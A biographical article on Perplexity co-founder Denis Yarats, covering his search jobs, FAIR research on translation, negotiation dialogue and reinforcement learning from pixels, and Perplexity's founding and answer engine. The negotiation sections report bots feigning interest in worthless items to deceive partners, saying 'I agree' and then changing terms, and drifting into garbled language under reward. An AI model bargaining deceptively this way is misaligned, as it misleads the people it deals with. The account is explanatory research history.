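# Denis Yarats: from Facebook AI Research and NYU to chief technology officer of Perplexity

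## Search engineering and language research at Facebook, to 2019

Denis Yarats is a computer scientist from Belarus and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Perplexity, a San Francisco company. Its main product is an answer engine, a search tool that writes an answer from web pages and cites them instead of only listing links. When WSN (2025), New York University's student newspaper, interviewed Yarats in October 2025, Perplexity was valued at 20 billion dollars. He had previously spent more than ten years working on search and machine learning for other employers.

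### From Gomel to Facebook

Yarats comes from Gomel (Homiel in Belarusian) and studied mathematics and computer science at Belarusian State University in Minsk. In 2008 he did well in Google Code Jam, a timed programming contest. Some biographies call him a finalist, while Nasha Niva's *Forbes Included Two Belarusians in the Top Richest Immigrants in the USA* places him in a "European final" in Zurich. Furrow (2008), writing for the organisers in *A Toast to Code Jam 2008*, counted more than 11,000 entrants online, 500 semi-finalists at a regional stage and 100 finalists in Mountain View, California. The Zurich event was therefore most likely the European leg of the semi-finals.

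His first engineering job was in Moscow, on Yandex Maps, a service of the Russian search company Yandex. The dates of the American jobs that followed come from The Org, a directory of company staff. He was a software engineer on Microsoft's Bing search engine from November 2011 to September 2013, then worked at the question-and-answer site Quora until June 2016. At Quora he was a technical lead on the machine-learning team, and Johnny Ho, later a co-founder of Perplexity, was also an engineer there. In June 2016 he joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR), where The Org lists him as an AI research scientist for all six years. He began a doctorate at New York University while at FAIR.

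### Some machine-learning terms

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes those numbers to improve the output. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, based on the words so far. It produces sentences by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities and adding it to the text.

Supervised learning trains a network on examples that people have made. Training a language model this way raises the probability of the word that a person actually wrote. In reinforcement learning, the program has no correct answer to copy. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable. The rule by which the program picks its next action is its policy. When the actions are words, the language model itself is the policy.

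### Translation without recurrence

Yarats was the fourth of five authors on *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017), a paper on machine translation. The leading systems of the time used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time because each step depends on a summary of the previous words. Gehring and colleagues instead used convolutions, small filters that each process a fixed window of neighbouring words. A graphics chip can process all the windows of a training sentence at once. Stacking layers increases the number of words that can influence each output, so six layers of width five cover 25 words.

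On a standard English-to-German test, the convolutional model scored 25.16 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 24.61 for Google's recurrent system. On English to French, it scored 40.51 against 39.92. It was also much faster. In its fastest setting, it translated 6,003 sentences in 327 seconds on an old graphics card, while Google had reported 3,028 seconds on a stronger one.

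The lead did not last, as Google researchers published the transformer the same year. This design drops both recurrence and convolution and relies on attention, a learned weighting of which other words matter for the current one. Sergey Markov, interviewed in Наука и инновации's *Эпоха разумных систем* (2025), describes it as the basis of most modern generative models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The convolutional model already had attention in every layer of the half that writes the translation, so the two designs were more similar than their unequal later success suggests.

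### Teaching a program to bargain

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal*, tried to train a program to negotiate in ordinary English. Two players have to divide five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which always total 10 points for the whole pile. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. Both score zero if either player walks away, which is allowed after ten turns, or if they record different versions of the deal.

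One negotiation from the paper involved four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the program, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. For the human partner, each book was worth 1 point, and each hat and the ball were worth 2 points apiece. The program first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, and the person refused. The program then asked for just the hats, and the person accepted.

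| Split | Program's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demand: program takes books and hats | 10 | 2 |
| Agreed deal: program takes hats only | 10 | 6 |
| A split nobody proposed: one hat each, person takes the rest | 5 | 8 |

Giving up the books looked like a concession and was worth 4 points to the person, but the program lost nothing by it. Lewis and colleagues describe this as feigning interest in a worthless item to "compromise" on it later, and they write that their agents learned to deceive without being designed to. They report numerous cases but give no count. "Deceive" may be too strong a word for the evidence. Asking for worthless items carries no direct penalty in this game, and a program that had only learned to open high would produce the same transcript.

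Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 15 cents per conversation to play the game with each other, and collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios. They first trained a recurrent network to imitate these dialogues by predicting every word on both sides of the conversation and then the final split. The network wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because it gave in too easily.

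The next stage was self-play, in which a program practises against a copy of itself. At the end of each practice conversation the program received its points as reward, and the training spread that reward back over the words it had written. If a conversation of $T$ words ends with score $r$, the word at position $t$ gets a credit of

$$\gamma^{T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average score so far and $\gamma$ is 0.95. Suppose the average is 6 and the program has just scored 10. Its last word gets a credit of about 4, and a word twenty places earlier gets about 1.4. Positive credit makes a word more probable in that context and negative credit makes it less so. Nothing in the formula refers to grammar or meaning.

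Before each reply, the program drafted ten candidates and simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, then sent the one with the best average score. It could run these simulations, which Lewis and colleagues call dialogue rollouts, because it had learned to predict its partner's words as well as its own. Rollouts correct a bias in programs that only imitate people. There are fewer ways to say yes than to make a counter-offer, so "yes" tends to be the more probable reply even when it is the worse one. Rollouts also make bluffing more likely. The people in the dataset were mostly honest, so a program that only imitates them rarely produces a misleading sentence, but one that plans ahead will choose such a sentence if it scores well.

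In the scores below, the program's points come first and the opponent's second.

| Program | Against the imitation model | Against people, all talks | Against people, agreed deals only | Talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 – 5.5 | 4.7 – 5.8 | 6.2 – 7.6 | 76.5% |
| With self-play | 7.1 – 4.2 | 4.3 – 5.0 | 6.4 – 7.5 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 – 5.1 | 5.2 – 5.4 | 7.1 – 7.4 | 72.1% |
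| With both | 8.3 – 4.2 | 4.6 – 4.2 | 8.0 – 7.1 | 57.2% |

Each addition improved results against the imitation model. In negotiations with humans, agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed supervised ones, as the paper's introduction states, but only when failed talks were excluded. With those talks counted as zeros, both versions with self-play scored slightly below the plain imitation model, and only the version with planning alone scored higher. The version with both additions outscored the people it faced, and Facebook's engineering blog wrote that the best agent matched human negotiators, but more than four in ten of that version's conversations ended with no deal and no points for either side. Two people bargaining with each other had reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

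Lewis and colleagues convincingly attribute this to the self-trained programs' tendency to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. That worked on a simulated partner, which usually gave way, but people often preferred zero points to giving in. The programs also often opened with "deal" or "I agree" and then proposed something different, which annoyed their human partners. Those partners believed they were talking to other people, and few seem to have noticed that they weren't.

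### The "secret language" of July 2017

Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017, and the early coverage was calm. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) presented it as a step towards better digital assistants. Sneha (2017), writing for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced what followed in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*. On 14 July, Co.Design published an article by Mark Wilson asking whether to stop AI from inventing languages that humans cannot understand. It quoted two negotiating bots, Bob, who wrote "I can can I I everything else", and Alice, who wrote "Balls have zero to me to me" and kept repeating "to me".

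The drift follows from the credit formula, in which reward depended only on the deal. A garbled sentence that led to a good split therefore became more probable, just as a grammatical one would. A partner that keeps to human English limits this somewhat, because strange wording is less likely to get a useful answer from it. When the partner is also learning, that limit disappears, and the pair can settle on any wording that earns points. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, interprets one such line as shorthand in which repeating "i" indicated the number of items wanted.

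The researchers already knew this. They wrote in their June paper that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language" and described two precautions. They froze the practice partner, a copy of the imitation model, so that only one side learned. After every four updates from reward, they made one supervised update on the human dialogues, which kept the wording closer to English. Facebook's blog post, published a month before the Co.Design article, explained the frozen partner in nearly the same terms.

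Alarmed press coverage appeared at the end of July, a few days after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had argued in public about the dangers of AI. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that the company had acted because "things got out of hand". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), which debunked the story, gave other examples of the coverage. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian broadcaster Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

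Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, responded on Facebook on 31 July. Batra wrote that agents inventing their own languages was a well-established sub-field with decades of publications, and that agents pursuing a reward often find unintuitive ways to get it. Batra also said that changing the parameters of an experiment was not "shutting down AI". Netimperative quoted Batra's argument that, if it were, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI each time they stopped a job on a machine. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), an agency report, carried the rebuttal but also repeated the shutdown claim. Mike Lewis, the lead author, had already explained to Co.Design that the team wanted bots that could talk to people. Wilson told BOOM that Facebook had reprogrammed the system, though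 doing so had "probably" meant switching it off for a moment.

Yarats appears to have made no public comment. Lewis and Batra spoke publicly about the paper in 2017, and Kahn interviewed Batra in February 2026, when posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, set off similar headlines about bots wanting a private language. Kahn points out that the resemblance is shallow. The Facebook bots changed their wording because they were in training, while the Moltbook agents ran on finished language models that had learned mostly from human text. Batra remarked that this text no doubt included the 2017 coverage.

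### Separating the plan from the wording

Yarats's next paper addressed the cause of the drift. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2018, Yarats and Lewis (2017) argue that the earlier model used the same parameters for bargaining strategy and for English, so rewarding one could damage the other. They also describe the gibberish less charitably than Kahn does, writing that a model in self-play can score highly with "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that were absent from its partner's training. On that account, some of the "language" may have worked by disrupting the partner's network rather than by conveying information.

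Their remedy was to decide what to say before deciding how to say it. They first trained a network to replace each message with one of 50 codes, and to predict from the codes alone what the other side would answer and what deal would result. Exact wording helps little with those predictions, so the codes came to represent a message's effect on the negotiation. With two books, a hat and two balls on the table, "i can give you the hat and 1 ball" and "i would like the books and a ball", which propose the same split in mostly different words, got the same code.

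In the finished system, one component picks a code using the item values, and another turns the code into English without access to them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the first component. The codes also improved planning. Ten candidate sentences may all paraphrase one offer, but candidates drawn from different codes are more likely to be different offers, which raised the average score against a non-planning opponent from 7.81 to 8.41.

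Yarats and Lewis tested the system in 1,415 conversations on Mechanical Turk. With planning, it averaged 7.45 points against people, compared with 6.99 for the older design. Its partners rated its language 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for the older design and 3.85 for other humans. The program mostly stopped stubbornly repeating messages, doing so in 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% for a model trained in the older way. But the new model contradicted itself within a message more often than a comparable baseline (23 times versus 11 in a thousand dialogues), and the planning versions still announced agreement while changing the terms.

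The ratings are weak evidence about the drift, since reinforcement learning lowered them only slightly for either design. A better test is how well each model still predicted real human dialogues after training on reward. The two designs differed clearly on this test. Adjusting every parameter produced high scores but poor language, while adjusting only the choice of code raised the scores and kept the language close to human.

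Outside language research, Yarats and Jerry Ma published quasi-hyperbolic momentum in 2019. The method updates a network's parameters by averaging a plain training step with one that carries over the direction of earlier steps. *Both Asymptotic and Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum using Increasing Batch Size* (2025) studies the method's convergence.

*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu et al., 2019), on which Yarats and Hengyuan Hu shared first authorship, kept the division between plan and execution but expressed the plan in plain English. The researchers used a simple real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. They had people play in pairs against scripted opponents. The instructor could only write orders, such as to send all but one peasant to mine, and the executor carried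 them out. This produced 5,392 games and about 76,000 instructions, most of them unique.

Hu and colleagues then trained one network to imitate the instructors and another to imitate the executors, without reinforcement learning. The pair won 57.9% of their games and lost 30.5% against a network that copied human actions directly, without instructions. Much of the advantage came from processing the instructions as language. When the executor treated each instruction as an unrelated symbol, the win rate fell to 49.6%. When it used the words but ignored their order, so that it could not distinguish "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon", it won 54.2%. Having more instructions to choose from also helped. An instructor limited to the 50 most common won 47.8% of its games, ten points fewer than one with 500.

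## Doctoral research on reinforcement learning from pixels, to 2022

During his years at FAIR, Yarats moved from language to control, which involves training a program to move a body. In his main papers, the body was simulated. On his NYU page from early 2022, Yarats names Rob Fergus and Lerrel Pinto as his advisers at the university and Alessandro Lazaric as his adviser at FAIR. He was also a visiting student in Pieter Abbeel's robot learning group at the University of California, Berkeley. WSN includes Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, among the professors who oversaw his research, but Yarats does not name LeCun as an adviser or list any papers with him as a co-author.

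### Why images were harder than coordinates

Most of this work used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of physics simulations in which a program performs tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a perfect score is 1,000. The program can receive either the body's exact positions and speeds, which for the walker are 24 numbers, or only three consecutive colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, which are 63,504 numbers. From the frames, it has to infer where the limbs are and how fast they are moving.

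In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how much performance fell when an algorithm learned from images instead of the simulator's state. They trained both versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, for the same number of episodes on each task. They also compared them with PlaNet, which uses only images too but learns to predict what will happen next and plans with those predictions.

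| Task | SAC from pixels | PlaNet from pixels | SAC from exact states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 645 | 659 | 945 |
| Walker walk | 33 | 949 | 974 |
| Ball in cup catch | 593 | 861 | 981 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 758 | 802 | 860 |
| Reacher easy | 121 | 949 | 953 |
| Cheetah run | 366 | 701 | 836 |

SAC trains two networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates the Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less. Training adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. With pictures as input, both networks also need an encoder, a convolutional network that compresses the frames into 50 numbers. The encoder held over 90% of the program's parameters, and plain SAC trained it only on the reward. PlaNet's predictions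 gave its encoder much more to learn from, which is why PlaNet could do well on tasks where SAC made little progress.

Model-based methods like PlaNet learn a model of how the world changes. They are complicated, with several training objectives to balance. In each of his three main papers, Yarats tried to get comparable results from model-free methods, which learn only what to do.

### SAC-AE: rebuilding the picture

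Adding a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the frame from the 50 numbers, can give the encoder more to learn from. The two together form an autoencoder, and its error on each pixel provides a training signal even when the reward is zero. Earlier researchers had found that training the autoencoder and the policy together worked badly, and Yarats and his co-authors wanted to know why.

Yarats and his colleagues first trained the encoder only on reconstruction, and SAC learned from its output. Updating the encoder more often helped, but even with an update at every step, the program scored below one given exact states. Reconstruction gives no special weight to details that matter for the task, so a thin leg counts for little because it covers few pixels. They therefore let SAC's training adjust the encoder too, but training became unstable and scores fell below those of the first version.

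Yarats and colleagues found two causes. The first was randomness in the variational autoencoder they had used. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution and draws the code from it at random, so the same frame gave a slightly different code each time. Scores rose when they reduced this randomness. The second cause was the actor's training, which adjusts parameters to raise the critic's rating. The actor and critic share the encoder, so if those parameters include the encoder's, each update also changes the critic.

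Yarats and his colleagues replaced the variational autoencoder with one that always gives the same code for the same frame, and constrained it by penalizing large codes and large decoder weights. They also blocked the actor's updates from reaching the encoder, so that only the critic and the reconstruction trained it. This loses little, because SAC's actor learns about the task from the critic anyway, but it did slow the encoder's learning. To compensate, they let the encoder catch up faster in the second, trailing copy of the critic that SAC uses to compute its training targets.

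The finished method, SAC-AE, matched PlaNet and another model-based method, SLAC, on the six tasks. When the researchers added coloured balls bouncing in the background, PlaNet and SLAC did drastically worse, while SAC-AE still performed well. The balls were a milder distraction than the clutter of a real robotics laboratory, but they exposed a weakness of models that have to predict the whole scene, because such models must predict the balls as well.

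### DrQ: shifting the picture

The next method, DrQ (data-regularized Q), dropped the decoder. It came out in April 2020 in a paper that Yarats lists as *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*. He and Ilya Kostrikov shared first authorship, and Fergus was the third author.

DrQ attributes the difficulty of learning from pixels to overfitting. A large encoder trained on little experience can memorise the images it has seen and assign quite different values to the same situation shifted by a few pixels. One of the paper's experiments supports this. Training four times as often on each new piece of experience worsened results on some tasks without DrQ, but helped when DrQ was used.

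The remedy is data augmentation, long routine in image recognition. DrQ pads an 84 by 84 frame with 4 extra pixels on every side by repeating the edge pixels. It then cuts an 84 by 84 window at random from the resulting 92 by 92 image. The window can start at any of nine rows and nine columns, so a frame has 81 possible versions, including the original. If the window starts one row down and six columns across from the top-left corner of the padded image, the picture moves 3 pixels down and 2 to the left. The top row then appears three extra times and the rightmost column two extra times, while the bottom three rows and the two leftmost columns are lost.

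A walker that has moved by 3 pixels should still do the same thing with its legs, and its prospects are the same. DrQ builds that into the critic's training. Each stored experience consists of a situation $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. Write $f(s,\nu)$ for the frames of $s$ after a random shift $\nu$. The critic's target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{Q}\big(f(s',\nu'_k),\,a'_k\big)$$

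and training reduces the error

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(Q\big(f(s,\nu_m),a\big)-y\Big)^2$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the trailing copy of the critic, $a'_k$ is the action that the policy picks on seeing the $k$-th shifted version, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. (SAC adds a bonus for varied actions, which these formulas leave out.) In the main control experiments $K$ and $M$ were both 2.

Suppose the reward is 0.5 and the trailing critic gives values of 40 and 44 for two shifted copies of the next situation. Their average is 42, so the target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 42, or 42.08. If the critic now gives 41 and 45 for two shifted copies of the current situation, training moves both values towards 42.08. Averaging makes the target less dependent on any one shift, and using the same target for both copies trains the critic to give similar values whatever the shift.

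Random shifts worked best of the six image alterations the team compared, which also included small rotations, blanked-out squares and flips. Flips worked less well because a mirror image of a cheetah running right shows it running left, so the stored action no longer fits the picture.

DrQ beat Dreamer, PlaNet's successor, on 12 of 15 control suite tasks. In many cases it matched the scores of SAC trained on exact states instead of pixels, a gap that SAC-AE was designed to close.

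The team also tested DrQ on Atari 100k, which allows a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 video games. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. A plain game-playing network had a median score of 0.058, and adding DrQ raised it to 0.268. The best competing method, CURL from Berkeley, had 0.248. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, after another researcher helped the team find an error in its evaluation script. The medians make DrQ look slightly better than it was, since CURL scored higher on 18 of the 26 games. DrQ had the higher median because its scores in the middle of the range were better. The Atari version used $K = M = 1$, so averaging did not contribute to the result.

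### RAD and the meeting with Srinivas

DrQ went online on 28 April 2020, and a Berkeley group posted nearly the same idea two days later, on Thursday, in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), or RAD. Its six authors included Michael Laskin, Kimin Lee, Pinto, Abbeel and Aravind Srinivas, later a co-founder of Perplexity. VentureBeat's *UC Berkeley researchers open source RAD to improve any reinforcement learning algorithm* (2020), published on 2 May, also dated RAD's release to that Thursday and the NYU paper's to earlier in the same week.

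RAD alters the images but leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. This corresponds to $K = M = 1$ in DrQ's notation, so the DrQ team described RAD as a special case of their method with different alterations. The Berkeley team's RAD paper covered many more kinds of alteration than DrQ, such as cropping, colour changes and random convolutions, and applied them to more than one learning algorithm. It also tested whether they helped a program play game levels it had never seen, whereas DrQ was tested only on the task it had trained on. Both groups called the other's paper concurrent work.

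The coincidence is less striking because Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel had posted CURL earlier that month, and it already made two altered copies of each image and trained the encoder to give them similar codes. RAD dropped that extra objective and did better on the control suite. Irpan (2020) reviewed all three papers a week later in *A Reinforcement Learning Potpourri* and pointed out that random cropping was not new, since a robotics project Irpan had worked on two years earlier used it. The size of the effect surprised Irpan, and these were the first papers to isolate and measure it carefully. Irpan had run similar comparisons before, with consistent results, but never on standard benchmarks.

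Yarats traces his acquaintance with Srinivas to those two days. "It's funny that's how we started talking and collaborating", he recalled in *From Research to Real-World Impact*, an article from NYU's entrepreneurship office. The article wrongly describes his paper as one on reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method, known mainly from chatbots such as ChatGPT, trains a model on people's judgements of its output. DrQ used no human judgements, because the simulator or the game supplied every reward.

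Srinivas completed his Berkeley doctorate in 2021 with the dissertation *Representation Learning for Perception and Control*, written under his full surname (Lakshminarayanan, 2021). Abbeel chaired his committee. Yarats later wrote papers with Laskin, Lee, Pinto and Abbeel. Yarats's publication list includes no papers with Srinivas, so their collaboration seems to have produced no joint publication.

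### DrQ-v2: a humanoid from pictures alone

By 2021 the easier control tasks were close to solved, but no model-free method could make the suite's humanoid walk from images. The humanoid has 21 joint controls, and it mostly falls over when a program starts with random movements. Yarats, Fergus and colleagues changed much of DrQ to make it walk in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021).

| | DrQ | DrQ-v2 |
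|---|---|---|
| Underlying algorithm | SAC | DDPG |
| Real rewards counted before the critic's estimate takes over | 1 | 3 |
| Shifted copies of each situation | 2 | 1 |
| Smoothing after the shift | none | each pixel averaged over its four nearest |
| Stored experiences | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Experiences per update | 512 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Simulation frames per second in training | 28 | 96 |

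DrQ-v2 replaced SAC with DDPG, although DDPG is older and usually weaker. SAC adjusts the randomness of its actions automatically, and the team found that on hard tasks this randomness could collapse too soon, after which the program stopped trying new things. DDPG picks a single action and adds noise that the programmer sets. In DrQ-v2 the standard deviation of this noise falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 over 500,000 steps. (The formula printed in the paper has it rising instead, evidently by mistake.) A similar schedule appeared in *On the Model-Based Stochastic Value Gradient for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 conference paper by Brandon Amos, Sam Stanton, Yarats and Andrew Gordon Wilson.

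DDPG also makes it easy to use several real rewards in the critic's target:

$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \min\big(\bar{Q}_1, \bar{Q}_2\big)$$

The last term uses the lower of two critics' estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Since the sum includes three real rewards, each update carries information about a success back three steps instead of one. This is less simple in SAC, because its bonus for varied actions has to be included at every step.

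DrQ-v2, released a year after DrQ, still shifts the images but uses one shifted copy at a time, dropping the averaging that had distinguished DrQ from RAD.

DrQ-v2 learned to stand, walk and run as a humanoid from images. Yarats and colleagues believed it was the first model-free method to do so, though DreamerV2, a model-based method, had done it slightly earlier. Both needed around 30 million steps, which took DrQ-v2 86 hours and DreamerV2 340 hours on the same single-GPU machine. Most other tasks took DrQ-v2 about 8 hours. Its times roughly equal the step limit for each group of tasks divided by 96 frames per second, so they measure full training runs, and it may have mastered some tasks sooner. DreamerV2 still learned from less experience on a few tasks, including Finger Turn Hard, and the team did not determine why.

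The team credited their faster code with making the humanoid task solvable, because it let them try many more variations. They also argued that rising hardware demands were restricting the field to a few well-equipped laboratories, and released their code for people with one graphics card.

### Exploring without a task

All three methods need someone to define a reward before training begins. Yarats's other main line of work studied what a program could usefully do before then. Proto-RL, which he presented with Fergus, Lazaric and Pinto at the ICML conference in 2021, groups the images a program has seen into clusters and rewards the program for reaching unfamiliar ones, so that it already has a trained encoder and varied experience when it is given a task. URLB, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, followed the same year with Yarats and Laskin as joint first authors, and compares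 such methods on common tasks. ExORL, which Yarats and David Brandfonbrener led and submitted in early 2022, records programs exploring without a task, adds rewards to the recordings afterwards, and trains new programs from the recordings alone.

### The methods in 2026

Researchers still use DrQ-v2, mainly as a baseline. *V-Simba* (August 2026) calls it the de facto architecture for many recent methods that learn from images, but says its small network leaves room for improvement in stability and capacity. *FlashSAC* (2026) supports the point about stability. In its tests on eight control tasks, DrQ-v2 learned from little experience but failed to converge on several, including Finger Turn Hard, the task on which DreamerV2 had beaten it in 2021. FlashSAC still used DrQ-v2's small encoder, three-frame stack and three-step rewards for its own image experiments.

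DrQ-v2's scores on harder simulated bodies now look very low. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) introduces the confusingly named DR.Q and leaves out tasks that existing methods had already mastered. After a million steps of learning to make a simulated dog stand up, DrQ-v2 scored 43 out of 1,000 and DR.Q scored 700. On acrobot swing-up, a task with a two-jointed pendulum, they scored 168 and 324. The 2021 DrQ-v2 paper allowed more training, with three million steps for the acrobot and thirty million for the humanoid, but DrQ was originally promoted for learning from little experience.

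The gap is narrower in simulated robot manipulation. *VIGOR* (October 2026) needed 740 episodes to reach the highest of three performance levels on the Robosuite tasks. DrQ-v2 came second with 1,365, and many other methods never reached that level.

The random shift has stayed in use longer than the rest. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning from images to a diffractometer, an instrument used to study crystals by how they scatter radiation. Its main algorithm was the newer DrM, but random shifts significantly improved both DrM and plain SAC.

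### Whether he finished the doctorate

Some profiles credit Yarats with a PhD from NYU, but WSN reports that he spent four years there and left the programme early for the start-up. NYU's web pages don't show whether he completed the degree. Its *Ph.D. Achievements* page lists Dzianis Yarats, the Belarusian form of his name, for the Jacob T. Schwartz PhD Fellowship in 2022 and the Harold Grad Memorial Prize in 2023. The computer science department's *Alumni* list also includes that name, but former students choose whether to appear there, and the entries don't give degrees or years.

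Yarats received a prize in 2023, the year after he co-founded Perplexity, so he may have finished his degree while working at the company. However, WSN's description of his departure as "a leap of faith" fits better with him leaving without a degree.

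## Founding Perplexity and building its answer engine, 2022 to 2024

By early 2022, Yarats and Srinivas had been in touch for nearly two years, and both saw that OpenAI's GPT language models were getting strong enough to build a company on. Around June, Srinivas left OpenAI and Yarats left Meta, formerly Facebook. Yarats gave this account in Unusual Ventures' *Perplexity’s product-market fit journey*, a podcast interview from April 2024, when Perplexity had about 10 million monthly users.

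Srinivas and Yarats were both researchers and knew they needed someone strong on product and engineering. Yarats brought in Johnny Ho, his friend from Quora, who had once placed first at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. In *Perplexity*, Hill and Segal name a fourth founder, Andy Konwinski, who had already co-founded the data company Databricks. Srinivas became chief executive, Yarats chief technology officer and Ho chief strategy officer. Hill and Segal list no post for Konwinski. Yarats remembers "three of us" building the prototypes, so Konwinski probably contributed more as an experienced founder than as a programmer.

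### From database queries to search

The founders wanted to build a search engine from the start but thought nobody would fund one. In about July 2022 they began with a narrower tool that used an OpenAI model to translate plain English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and then ran the queries. Yarats recalls the model as "DaVinci2", and Hill and Segal call it Codex. Both are probably right, since OpenAI had a Codex model named code-davinci-002.

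The team filled their database with Twitter data, which was then easy to download. A user could ask how many of Elon Musk's followers had more than a million followers. No web page is likely to contain that number, but a database query can compute it by matching Musk's followers against a table of follower counts. The founders showed this demo to LeCun in his office at NYU. LeCun, who spent a lot of time on Twitter, liked the demo and became an early investor.

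They kept experimenting with general search on the side. By October 2022 they had a bot in Slack, a workplace chat program, and asked it about unfamiliar subjects, such as medical insurance for their employees. Yarats calls the bot the first prototype of Perplexity.

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November. Early users complained that it made things up and gave no sources, problems the Slack bot already addressed. The team built a simple website for their prototype in two days and posted it on Twitter "as a joke". NYU dates the launch to a week after ChatGPT's. Yarats says this version was slow and worked badly, but people praised it anyway. The team expected interest to fade over Christmas, but in early January 2023 they found that traffic had grown, and they dropped the database tool along with about four months of work.

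Hill and Segal also attribute the change to Twitter's announcement in February 2023 that it would end free access to its data. This is unlikely to have been the main cause, because they date the launch of an improved search product, with sources and follow-up questions, to January. The announcement may just have removed any reason to go back. The search product reached 2 million monthly users within four months.

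The company's name comes from the founders' research, where perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. Yarats described it to NYU as a synonym of entropy, though strictly it is the exponential of entropy. A model that assigns equal probability to eight possible next words has an entropy of 3 bits and a perplexity of $2^3$, or 8.

### One question through the answer engine

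Perplexity uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. One question the BBC asked Perplexity in 2025 was why Birmingham's bin men had gone on strike.

The answer engine first searches for pages about the strike. Perplexity initially got its results from Microsoft's Bing, and later built its own crawler, which collects web pages, and its own index, which makes them searchable. Yarats calls Google's search probably the most sophisticated system ever built, but he argues that an answer engine's index can be simpler. Google's engineers had to design many ranking signals by hand. In an answer engine, a language model reads the results before the user does and can take over part of that work.

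The engine next has to choose which passages the model will read. Including more passages raises recall, the share of relevant material that is included, but usually lowers precision, the share of included material that is relevant. Longer inputs also cost more and take longer to process. The engine also has to consider how recent a passage is, because an article from the first week of a strike may describe an offer that the union has since rejected.

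The engine also chooses a model, and Yarats says the right choice depends on the query. A small model can probably summarise a few news reports about Birmingham, while a request to compare the dispute with earlier strikes might need a larger one. Perplexity first used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later added its own versions of two openly available models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 70B, which have about 7 and 70 billion parameters. Yarats says much of the work is directing each query to a suitable system. This orchestration has to balance accuracy, speed and cost, and users had taught him that "nobody wants to wait for an answer". He considers it the company's core competence.

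Finally, the model writes a few paragraphs, with numbers that link statements to pages. *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, points out that nothing in this step guarantees that a statement appears on the page its number links to.

Yarats's answer to this problem draws on his research field. He told Unusual Ventures that the company designs the reward used in training so that the model will "refuse to answer if there is no support". He gave no numbers, but the principle is simple. Suppose a supported answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and an unsupported answer loses 3. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being supported, answering earns on average

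$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

which is better than refusing only when $p$ is above 0.75. If unsupported answers cost nothing, guessing always pays. The method depends on how well the company can detect missing support during training, since an invented detail that gets past the check earns the full reward. Yarats added that other products might tolerate hallucination because it makes them more engaging.

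### Data before models

Critics called Perplexity a "wrapper", a thin product around someone else's model. Yarats accepts the word and thinks being a wrapper was the company's best decision. A few years earlier, a start-up would have had to collect data and train a model before it could find out whether anyone wanted the product. By paying to use OpenAI's model, Perplexity could launch first and later replace the parts it had not built itself.

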